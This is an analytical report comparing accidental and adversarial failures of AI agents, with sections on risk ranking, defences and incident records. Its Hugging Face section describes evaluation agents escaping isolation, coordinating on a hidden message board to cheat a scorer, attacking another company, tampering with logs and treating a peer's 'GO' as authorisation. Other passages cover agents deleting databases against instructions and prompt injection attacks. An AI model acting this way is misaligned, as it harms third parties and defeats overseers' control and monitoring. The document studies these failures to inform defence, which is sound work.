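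Security researchers also have an established route from discovery to publication. They can report a flaw privately to the company, wait for a fix, get the flaw listed in a public vulnerability database and then publish. Many companies pay bounties for these reports. Someone whose agent wipes a folder can usually report it only on a bug tracker or a support forum.

Accidents also tend to fall outside the categories that researchers and companies use. Alexey Grigorev blamed himself for the loss of DataTalks.Club's systems. Zhang, Dai and colleagues excluded users' mistakes from their study of bugs in coding agents, and Silva and Oduro counted the reliability of ordinary systems separately from safety. Both studies' choices made sense for their purposes, but an accidental deletion could be classed as a user error in one study and a reliability problem in another.

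Researchers' published demonstrations on shipped products almost always involve an attacker. This fits the explanation that bounties or easy publication draw researchers to attacks, but doesn't prove it. Researchers may study attacks because they consider them more dangerous, and showing that a product has an exploitable flaw nearly always means attacking it. Better evidence would come from interviewing researchers, or from comparing what they study before and after a company starts paying for reports of accidents.

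Cost is a weaker reason to avoid studying accidents than it was for researchers who built their test environments by hand a few years ago. The AI agents that Wang and colleagues used built replications of attacks and accidents for an average of $3.28 each. That average doesn't show what replicating an accident costs on its own, and it leaves out the work of designing the system. CVE-Genie, an earlier system that reproduces ordinary software vulnerabilities, cost $2.77 per vulnerability and succeeded with 428 of 841.

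Attacks can also be hard to reproduce, as the failed replications of published exploits showed. Wang and colleagues' tests of accidents also produced clear harm rates, and they reported each model's results to its developer, much as security researchers report flaws. Accident research can therefore adopt some of the practices that make attacks attractive to study.

### Agents could read before they could delete

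Al Hasan and Biswas trace the failures in their study mainly to the shift from suggesting code to executing it. A code-completion tool might suggest a command that wipes a folder, but a person has to run it. Much of the research they reviewed concerns these older tools. They also say that existing red-teaming tests for code models focus on explicit misuse.

Timing explains the shortage of research on accidents better than it explains the amount of research on attacks, because prompt injection also requires a model that acts on what it reads. But leaking data requires less access than deleting it. An assistant that can read private email and fetch a web page can leak a password, even if it has no permission to change files. Researchers could therefore study serious attacks on products that could not destroy anything.

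Accidents were less urgent before agents had access to files and databases, but researchers could already study them. ToolEmu, which tests agents for accidents, appeared in 2024, the same year as InjecAgent, which tests them against attacks.

Attackers were also involved in a larger share of publicly recorded incidents in 2025. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, the share was 79% that year and 43% in the first ten months of 2026. Someone choosing a research topic from the incidents known in 2025 could reasonably have picked attacks.

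That choice would have been partly circular, because researchers had produced much of the record themselves. Across both years, the catalogue has only 21 incidents that involve an attacker and are not researchers' demonstrations. It lists 50 attacks for 2025, so at least 29 of those were demonstrations.

If timing is the main cause, research on accidents should catch up as more agents gain the power to change things. The benchmarks of accidental harm released between April and November 2026 fit that prediction, so timing is the best-supported explanation for AI agents. That explanation would be much weaker if new benchmarks still focused mainly on attackers several years after destructive accidents became common.

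### Accidents make memorable stories too

If vivid stories influence what researchers study, they should draw attention to accidents as well as attacks. The Replit agent that said it had panicked and the PocketOS agent that listed the rules it had broken both made memorable stories.

The most widely covered incident in Wang and colleagues' catalogue is the attack on Hugging Face, in which no human attacker directed the agents. A reader who remembers it as a break-in could still count it as evidence that attackers are the main problem. The AI Incident Database, however, links far more news reports to the Claude Code espionage campaign, which involved human attackers, than to the Replit deletion, which did not. These examples suggest that the press favours dramatic incidents, whether or not they involve an attacker.

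People may therefore overlook dull failures because they are less salient, whatever their cause. An agent that replaces part of a source file with a placeholder makes a poor news story, as does one that picks an oversized database and runs up a bill for six months. If memorable stories do influence research, researchers could write many new tests for database deletion and still not test for these everyday losses.

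## When does a rare or adversarial failure deserve more weight than its count?

A rare failure deserves more weight than its count if it could do more harm than all the common failures combined and its probability is high enough to matter. Nobody has measured that probability for a disaster caused by AI agents. The case for giving such failures priority also relies on three other claims: a clean record doesn't prove that an agent is safe, attackers adapt to defences, and small failures are early signs of large ones. The first two claims are sound within limits. The evidence for the third is mixed and could support arguments for or against giving rare failures priority.

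### A huge loss and an unknown probability

Suppose agents delete 1,000 databases a year, at an average cost of $10,000 each, or $10 million in total. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that agents cause a single disaster costing $5 billion. The expected loss from the disaster is $50 million a year, five times the loss from deletions. On these figures the disaster deserves more attention, even though an incident catalogue would probably list many deletions and no disasters. The deletions matter more if the yearly chance of disaster is below 0.2%. At 0.1%, for example, the expected loss from the disaster is only $5 million a year.

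These figures are invented, and no public source gives a measured value to use in place of the 1%. If the chance of a disaster were 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. At 0.1% a year, it would be 99%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence about which figure is right, and agents have been in wide use for much less time than that.

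Estimates of the loss vary too. foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos* describes the debate over Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Some people thought such a model could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while others thought it was overhyped and that small, open models could do similar things. A $200 billion disaster would outrank the deletions if its yearly chance were above one in 20,000. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in 20,000 from one in 200,000, so the ranking depends on who makes the guess.

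Expected loss also doesn't account for who bears the cost. A thousand losses of $10,000 are spread across many organisations, most of which survive, while a single loss of $5 billion could bankrupt the company responsible and leave its victims without compensation. This is a reason to give the disaster more weight than its expected loss. The same reasoning applies to a $10,000 loss that could close a small business.

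Severe failures deserve more weight whatever their cause. A mistaken command could shut down a large cloud service, while many prompt injections would leak only something as minor as a calendar entry. Anyone who uses severity to justify research on attacks therefore has to argue that attacks are more likely than accidents to cause the largest losses. That is plausible, because an attacker can pick the most valuable target and keep going after the first success.

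### What a clean record can show

A failure that never happened in testing may still happen in use. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explained this to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death, using what is now called the rule of three, from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

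The rule follows from the chance that an agent with failure rate *p* gets through *n* runs without failing, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is about 5%. Higher rates make a clean result less likely, so 0.3% is roughly the highest rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence. An agent that passed all 1,000 tests could therefore still fail 3,000 times in a million runs. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

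A clean result also depends on how carefully the testers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly adverse effects were looked for, how many patients the study covered and for how long. Agents often don't mention harm they caused in their final message, so testers who read only that message could record no failures in 1,000 runs even if there were several.

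The rule is of little use for systems that companies have not yet deployed, because it assumes future runs will resemble the tested ones. A thousand clean runs by an agent that can only read files don't show how often it would delete them if it could. A new model, longer sessions or a company's real data could also change the rate. For disasters, the relevant trials are years of widespread use. It would take about 1,500 years without a disaster to rule out a yearly chance above 0.2%, the point at which the order in the example reverses.

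However, a failure rate that could be as high as 0.3% may be much lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire when people base decisions on it. Suppose a team tests one hazard 1,000 times and another 100 times, and sees no failures. The upper limits are 0.3% and 3%, so using them as estimates would make the second hazard look ten times as likely only because the team tested it less.

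Drug safety has a similar problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want companies to use the rule of three rather than counts of voluntary reports to estimate the frequency of side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. Their distrust of voluntary reports fits what we know about counts of agent failures. But the rule can overestimate the frequency of a side effect that nobody saw in the trials.

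The alternative is to start from an explicit estimate of the rate, called a prior, and update it with the test results. *The Role of Informative Priors* argues that the prior should include everything already known, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". After 1,000 runs without a failure, two common priors meant to assume as little as possible give average estimates of about 0.1% and 0.05%. The choice of prior would matter much more with only a few years of experience of widely used agents. A disaster estimate based on a stated prior is still a guess, but critics can see what it assumes.

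### Attackers choose where to strike

Attackers respond to defences. If a planted email fails, an attacker can try a web page or a calendar entry. When a company gives its agent a separate test database to prevent accidents, nobody is looking for another way to delete the live one.

An average attack success rate can understate the danger. Suppose an agent resists planted instructions 99% of the time in emails, web pages and shared documents, but only 70% of the time in calendar entries. In a test that covers the four equally, attacks would succeed about 8% of the time, but an attacker who discovers the weakness can use only calendar entries and succeed 30% of the time. Even by email, where each attempt has a 1% chance, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

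A low count of harmful attacks could mean that defences work or that attackers have had little to gain so far. An agent that only drafts emails is a less attractive target than one that pays invoices. Some evidence supports the first explanation, since most of the models Wang and colleagues tested were good at resisting planted instructions. In their tests of added defences, the five main models caused no harm when users had to confirm actions or when software tracked where data went. Filters that checked the wording of an action did worse because rephrased attacks still got some of the harm past them, which shows why the models' resistance may not last.

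AI is also making attackers more capable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known software flaw, and Epoch AI considers the advance on that skill clear.

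The evidence that Mythos Preview is much better at finding new flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data over the internet, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The organisations were looking for flaws to fix, so the rising count partly reflects better defence.

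Other estimates also point to rapid improvement. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that pace. The revision raises the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. If growth is that fast, the number of attacks in 2025 is a poor guide to the number in 2027.

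Sceptics of the alarm over AI hacking had reasonable evidence in the spring of 2026. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that, a month after Mythos was released, some security professionals thought the alarm was overblown. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggested that the results might depend more on skilled people directing the models than on fully autonomous hacking. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone directing them. That made the role of human direction much less reassuring, but it did not show that criminals had launched a wave of such attacks.

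Not all of this is evidence about prompt injection. A model that is good at exploiting software flaws helps an attacker break into a server, but it may not help them write an email that fools another company's agent. Wang and colleagues' catalogue shows only a modest increase in adversarial incidents between 2025 and 2026.

The adaptation argument is also weak because it can explain any number of attacks. A high count can be read as evidence that attackers are dangerous, and a low one as evidence that they are waiting for a better opportunity. The argument is useful only if it leads to a prediction that could fail, such as that harmful attacks on a product will increase after its agents gain the power to make payments. If several products gained that power and attacks on them did not increase, a low count would be more reassuring.

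### Do small failures predict large ones?

If small failures reliably came before large ones, researchers could use the common failures to predict the rare ones. Workplace safety researchers have tested this idea for decades. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, a pioneer of accident prevention, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers draw this ratio as a triangle, and many took it to mean that reducing minor accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

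Nobody can check how Heinrich got the ratio. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) describes a failed search for the original research. Even the people who revised Heinrich's book for a later edition had only the earlier editions to work from. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports Manuele's criticism that Heinrich changed the ratio between editions without explanation. Manuele also calls it a myth that reducing the number of accidents reduces severe injuries equally, because severe accidents can have different causes.

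Manuele also rejects Heinrich's claim that workers' unsafe acts cause 88% of accidents. In one of Manuele's examples, an employee dies after entering an area without testing for toxic gas, but managers had already cut the maintenance staff, tolerated skipped tests and refused to replace a failing gas alarm. Retraining workers would not have fixed the alarm, just as telling an agent to be more careful would have left the PocketOS token able to delete storage.

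The largest later test supports a weak form of the triangle. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. The table shows how much each additional incident multiplies the odds of a death, so 1.00 means no change.

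| Incident in the previous year | Considered alone | Adjusted for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every kind of incident predicts deaths when considered alone, but most of the effect disappears after the adjustment, partly because mines with more hours of work have more incidents of every kind. Yorio and Moore warn that the adjustment could also hide part of a real effect. The same problem affects agents, because a company that runs ten times as many agents will probably have more minor and serious failures, even if neither leads to the other.

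Yorio and Moore's results also depended on how they measured severity. After they adjusted for hours, mines that had lost 16 or fewer workdays to injuries in total were no more likely to have a death the next year than mines that had lost none. Mines that had lost more than 100 workdays had 2.69 times the odds of those with none. Fairly serious harm therefore predicted deaths better than minor harm did. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also found, with important caveats, that less severe incidents can predict deaths at the same mine. It used the same agency's databases, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

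Yorio and Moore cite one study in which minor and severe accidents had different causes, and another in which the causes were similar. For agents, a small failure is probably a useful warning when a larger one could happen in the same way. For example, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a storage volume through the same API, a warning that thousands of overwritten source files would not have given.

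If small failures reliably predicted disasters, the most common failures would deserve more attention, and separate research on rare ones would be less necessary. The case for studying disasters directly is stronger if their causes differ from those of small failures. Someone who argues that everyday failures predict catastrophe therefore cannot consistently call research on them a distraction.

### The Hugging Face incident

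The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to break into software using a known flaw. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full hacking ability. The agents got around the restrictions meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. According to Epoch AI, the test's creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the kind of break-in it asks for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, where they shared ways to cheat.

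The fullest account of the agents' reasons is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used the message board, including the 700 or so that joined the attack. The agents had found a way to produce the correct answers within hours, but they believed an automated scorer would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were worried about, so the attack did not improve their scores.

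OpenAI's first explanation differed slightly from METR's. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were trying to obtain the test's solutions and were "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. METR's explanation is better supported because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Both accounts describe cheating on a test, and neither gives any sign that the agents were trying to harm Hugging Face.

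METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part, some perhaps only briefly. Others refused, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Agents also tampered with records of their own actions, usually to deceive the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a short summary that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

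To Hugging Face, this looked like an ordinary attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, refers to an "attacker" and says the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible. It had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

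No person directed the attack, but many of OpenAI's agents knew that they were breaking into another company's systems. This makes it quite different from an accidental deletion such as the one at PocketOS, where the agent apparently didn't know it was deleting live data.

One exchange also resembled prompt injection. An agent hesitated because its task did not allow it to attack a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The message had the same effect as a planted instruction, although no person had planted it. OpenAI now plans to train its agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents.

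Threat models that assume an attacker were useful at Hugging Face, whose security team detected and contained the intrusion without knowing that no person was behind it. At OpenAI, a team looking only for outside attackers would have missed the danger, because it came from the company's own test. OpenAI did not run its usual monitoring of models' reasoning on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This is OpenAI's own estimate, made after it had begun improving its monitoring with hindsight.

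The useful warnings before the incident were smaller versions of the same behaviour, which supports the narrower claim about small failures. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. In early July, agents' activity caused an outage of an internal system. The leaders who handled the outage did not understand the significance of the message board, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations after making repairs. The company admits that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

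The evidence has limits. The METR investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and did not assess the company's safeguards. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators state that they disclosed every removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

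The July incident is strong evidence that agents can carry out a large attack that nobody ordered, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is. The incident took place during a hacking test with impossible tasks and reduced safeguards. In a later test, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI used ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt. Treating the incident as typical of everyday use would therefore greatly exaggerate the risk from OpenAI's products, though the later result is reassuring only where companies keep those protections on.

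### Catastrophic risk or present harm

People who put catastrophic risk first see the Hugging Face incident as a warning that may not be repeated. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and writes that it might be the last. Waiting for more cases makes sense for deleted databases, because companies learn from each loss and most survive, but it doesn't make sense for a disaster that nobody could reverse.

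The most extreme version of this view treats extinction as an almost unlimited loss, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs every present harm. Silva and Oduro, who criticise this view, quote the physicist Max Tegmark's argument that other issues "cease to even matter" once humanity is extinct. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI research, who considers the possibility of AI replacing humans as the dominant intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. The same reasoning would give priority to any imagined route to extinction, however unlikely, so researchers can't use it to choose between routes without estimating how likely each one is.

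Silva and Oduro prioritize present harm. They argue that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and that racism against Black people is already catastrophic for those who suffer it. Only 11% of the safety papers they studied mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers. Research on present harm also has the practical advantage that researchers can check whether it helps. For example, a company that separates its test and production databases can count the deletions that follow, but researchers cannot use a comparable count to check whether their work has reduced the chance of extinction.

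But future victims of a preventable disaster would matter just as much as today's victims, so today's harms should not automatically come first. Some defences take years to develop. If researchers waited for a confirmed disaster before studying how to prevent one, those defences would come too late for its victims.

Some work on AI agents would serve both priorities. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to stay within their permissions even when they find a password they could use. An agent that did both might not have deleted PocketOS's data after hitting a credential problem. Tighter permissions and closer monitoring would also help against accidents, attacks and agents that act on their own. These measures would not address discrimination in housing or employment, so research on those harms would still need its own money and attention.

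## How can frequency and severity be combined, and what would the ranking change?

The clearest way to combine frequency and severity is to estimate expected loss by multiplying the failure rate by the average loss per failure, with a range for each figure. The public record of agent failures is too sparse for this method to produce a reliable ranking. Wrong-target mistakes caused far more of the known incidents than prompt injection did, but prompt injection could rank higher on expected loss under plausible assumptions about the loss per failure and how often each type is reported. Companies can still act on the record, because several defences limit the damage from both accidents and attacks.

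### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers often rank failures by failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a procedure that the US military introduced in the late 1940s. A team lists the ways a system could fail and gives each one three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effects would be, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detectability is scored in reverse, so 10 means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure before it did harm. The team multiplies the three:

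risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability

The scores below are invented.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking a password | 8 | 2 | 9 | 144 |
| Deleting a live database | 9 | 3 | 5 | 135 |
| Overwriting unsaved work | 4 | 7 | 3 | 84 |

Detectability matters for agents because some harm stays hidden, such as the silent leaks in Zhong and colleagues' reports. Harm can also last even when someone notices it quickly. The owner of a deleted database sees the loss immediately, but can restore the data only if a backup exists.

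The standard objection to FMEA is that its scores are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the scores treats it as if it were. If the team had numbered its severity scale slightly differently and given a leaked password a 7, the leak's risk priority number would have fallen to 126, below the deleted database's, although neither failure had changed. Partly for such reasons, a joint handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the risk priority number in 2019 with a table of priorities that puts severity first.

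Al Hasan and Biswas also used ordinal grades for the severity of coding agents' failures. Grade 1 covers trivial style problems, and grade 3 covers silent degradation, such as an agent disabling security code so that failing tests pass. The grades are good for sorting reports, but adding them up would make one irreversible deletion, at grade 5, equal to five style problems.

### Expected loss with stated ranges

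Expected loss avoids the problem because rates and costs are real quantities, so doubling the cost doubles the loss. Suppose an agent acts on the wrong database in 2 to 20 of every 10,000 runs that could reach one, and each mistake costs $500 to $5,000. The expected loss is then $0.10 to $10 a run. Suppose it also leaks a password in 0.1 to 2 of every 10,000 runs, and each leak costs $10,000 to $200,000. That expected loss is $0.10 to $40 a run. The first range lies entirely within the second, so the estimates don't show which failure deserves attention first. Giving each failure a single risk priority number would hide this uncertainty.

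Multiplying the lowest frequency by the lowest severity, and the highest by the highest, gives too wide a range, because both extremes are unlikely to occur together. Analysts usually draw thousands of values from each range, multiply them in pairs, and count how often each failure ranks above the others.

The method needs cost figures that public sources seldom contain. Kumar and colleagues included fields for financial loss and reversibility in the Agent Incident Registry but left both out of their analysis because too few sources reported them.

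### Ranking by observed exploitation

Computer security has a partial solution for software flaws. Researchers disclose tens of thousands of flaws a year, many with high severity scores, but attackers use only a small share of them. Since 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has therefore kept a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA adds a flaw if it has an identifier in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear fix or workaround exists. Federal civilian agencies must fix each listed flaw by a deadline.

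Unlike CISA's list of flaws already exploited, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a forecast. FIRST, an association of security response teams, publishes a daily estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit each flaw within the next 30 days. The estimates come from a model trained on facts about each flaw, such as whether exploit code is public, and on attacks detected by network sensors. Neither CISA's list nor EPSS measures the damage to a particular company, so users have to add severity themselves.

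An equivalent list for agents would need identifiers for hazards as well as product flaws. For example, a test suite connected to a live database would not get a CVE identifier, because the customer set up that connection. Only 11 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports came from the US National Vulnerability Database, which is built on CVE identifiers. A list modelled directly on CISA's would therefore miss most accidents.

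The Registry already has permanent identifiers and a strict test for realised harm. Its curators could build a list like CISA's by grouping records that share a hazard and adding a fix to each group, such as separate credentials for the live database. An equivalent of EPSS would be much harder to build. Network sensors can recognise many attacks automatically, but no comparable network detects agents deleting the wrong folder, so developers would have to share logs of runs in which a hazard was present, including the runs that ended well.

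### How OWASP orders its lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The descriptions below follow the rules Kumar and colleagues used to match their records to the list.

| Position | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker's instructions redirect the agent |
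| 2 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool unsafely |
| 3 | Identity and privilege abuse | Abuse of credentials or inherited permissions |
| 4 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A hostile or altered tool, package or update |
| 5 | Unexpected code execution | Code runs where it should not be able to |
| 6 | Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored information affects later actions |
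| 7 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, intercepts or alters a message between agents |
| 8 | Cascading failures | A fault spreads beyond the place where it began |
| 9 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person acts on wrong or deceptive output |
| 10 | Rogue agents | The agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its intended bounds |

The order appears to be based on expert judgement. The list's official page (OWASP, 2025) credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes a review board with members from Microsoft, the Alan Turing Institute and NIST, the US standards agency. Neither gives a vote, a count or a severity score that would explain the positions. The post does link the risks to incidents, placing the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot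 under the first entry and the Replit deletion under the tenth.

Kumar and colleagues use the list only as an index of how failures happen, and it shouldn't be read as a ranking by frequency. They assigned 964 codes to 451 records, and 350 of those records got more than one code, so counts across the entries would include most events at least twice.

In August 2026, OWASP updated its separate list of risks in applications built on language models, using a different approach. The list's founder, Steve Wilson, said the project tested experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). According to ReversingLabs, a security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

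Practitioners still rank prompt injection first in OWASP's top ten, as they did in both earlier editions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that a ranking by incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

That may be true, but it justifies less than OWASP suggests. It is a good reason to keep existing defences against prompt injection and a weaker reason to add more. If defences are stopping most injections, the low count fairly reflects the remaining harm, and further spending might do more good elsewhere. The count would understate only the harm that would follow if teams stopped defending themselves.

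Votes and incidents agree better on "excessive agency", which means giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. It rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, thinks expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk.

### A ranking from 72 incidents

Wang and colleagues' 72 cases of real harm are the best published material for a worked example of this ranking. Five root causes account for 63 of the cases.

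| Root cause | Incidents | Share of 72 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | 32% | 22% to 43% |
| Unchecked authority | 21 | 29% | 20% to 41% |
| Goal overreach | 10 | 14% | 8% to 24% |
| Instruction disregard | 7 | 10% | 5% to 19% |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 3% | 1% to 10% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small counts. They assume a random sample of harmful failures, which these incidents are not, so they show only how far chance could move the shares.

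The order of adjacent causes in this table could easily be due to chance. If unchecked authority and goal overreach were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 10 would occur about 7% of the time. For instruction disregard and prompt injection, which split 7 to 2, the equivalent probability is about 18%. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two leading causes and prompt injection.

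The labelling also makes the ranking uncertain, since 17 incidents were given a different root cause in the blind relabelling. Moving seven incidents from wrong target to goal overreach would reverse the order of those two categories, though nothing suggests that the disagreements all run in that direction.

Nobody has published average costs for these causes, so the severity weights below are assumptions. Each weight is the cost of an average incident relative to that of an average wrong-target incident. Instruction disregard gets a narrow range because the same deletion can be labeled either instruction disregard or wrong target, as in the Replit case. Goal overreach gets a wider range because it includes agents that escape a sandbox and break into other systems. Prompt injection gets the widest because one planted message might expose only a calendar entry, or it might expose the password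 to a company's servers.

The correction for reporting is also an assumption. It is the number of incidents that occur for each one that reaches the catalogue, again relative to wrong-target failures. A factor of 10 for prompt injection means that its victims are a tenth as likely to notice and report the harm as victims of wrong-target failures.

| Root cause | Incidents | Relative cost | Count × cost | Reporting factor | Count × cost × reporting |
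|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | 1 | 23 | 1 | 23 |
| Unchecked authority | 21 | 0.5 to 2 | 10.5 to 42 | 1 to 2 | 10.5 to 84 |
| Goal overreach | 10 | 0.5 to 5 | 5 to 50 | 1 to 2 | 5 to 100 |
| Instruction disregard | 7 | 0.5 to 2 | 3.5 to 14 | 1 | 3.5 to 14 |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 1 to 20 | 2 to 40 | 1 to 10 | 2 to 400 |

Wrong target ranks above instruction disregard under every combination of these weights, but no other comparison holds under all of them. Prompt injection could rank first or last. The ranking varies this much because the assumed ranges are wide, so readers who think they have better estimates of severity can use their own.

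Prompt injection would overtake wrong target if its relative cost per case, multiplied by how many times less likely it is to be reported, exceeded 11.5 (23 wrong-target cases divided by 2 prompt injection cases). A tenfold gap in reporting would not be enough by itself. But if an average injection cost three times as much and were four times less likely to be reported, the product would be 12 and prompt injection would rank first. With only two cases of prompt injection, chance alone could put the break-even point anywhere from about 3 to 44.

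Attackers also use methods other than prompt injection. Comparing all 10 harmful attacks with the 62 accidents lowers the break-even figure to 6.2. None of these calculations includes a disaster that has not happened yet, which could do more harm than everything in the table combined.

### Staging file changes so that users can undo them

How much the ranking matters depends on what people can do about each failure. YoloFS, a filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues, is one defence that does not depend on the failure's cause. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area and leaves the real files untouched until the user accepts the changes. After each command, it tells the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. Because nobody can undo the reading of a secret, YoloFS asks the user before it lets an agent open a sensitive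 file.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. For example, a code checker deleted source files and a formatter deleted documentation. Some commands were short, readable scripts, while others hid the damage behind several layers of scripts or in a compiled program. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, Claude Code decompiled the program and asked the user before running it.

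With YoloFS, the real files survived in all 11 tasks. In eight, Claude Code noticed that the changes made no sense for the job and reversed them without help. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, even when a deployment script deleted the source code after copying it. YoloFS still held those changes for the user to reject, but the experiment did not test whether a busy user would spot them. Eleven small projects are too few to estimate the success rate precisely; eight out of 11 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 90%.

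The tests of ordinary work are more extensive. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the user had to respond to an average of 0.4 prompts per task, down from 0.9. Codex also needed 0.4, so YoloFS is not the only way to reduce interruptions. The test program chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, which real users may not do.

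YoloFS can hold back careless and malicious deletions in the same way, because it does not check why a command is dangerous. But it covers only files on the user's own machine, so it could not have reversed the PocketOS deletion, which went straight to the hosting company. The current version runs only on Linux.

### Defences in the rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues tested defences in about half of the incidents they rebuilt. Most of these defences came from the original report or the vendor's fix. They also wrote some adaptive variants, in which the same harmful action takes a different form to get past the defence. The totals below combine all five models.

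| Defence | Runs with harm | Runs with harm in adaptive variants |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of allowed actions, limited credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

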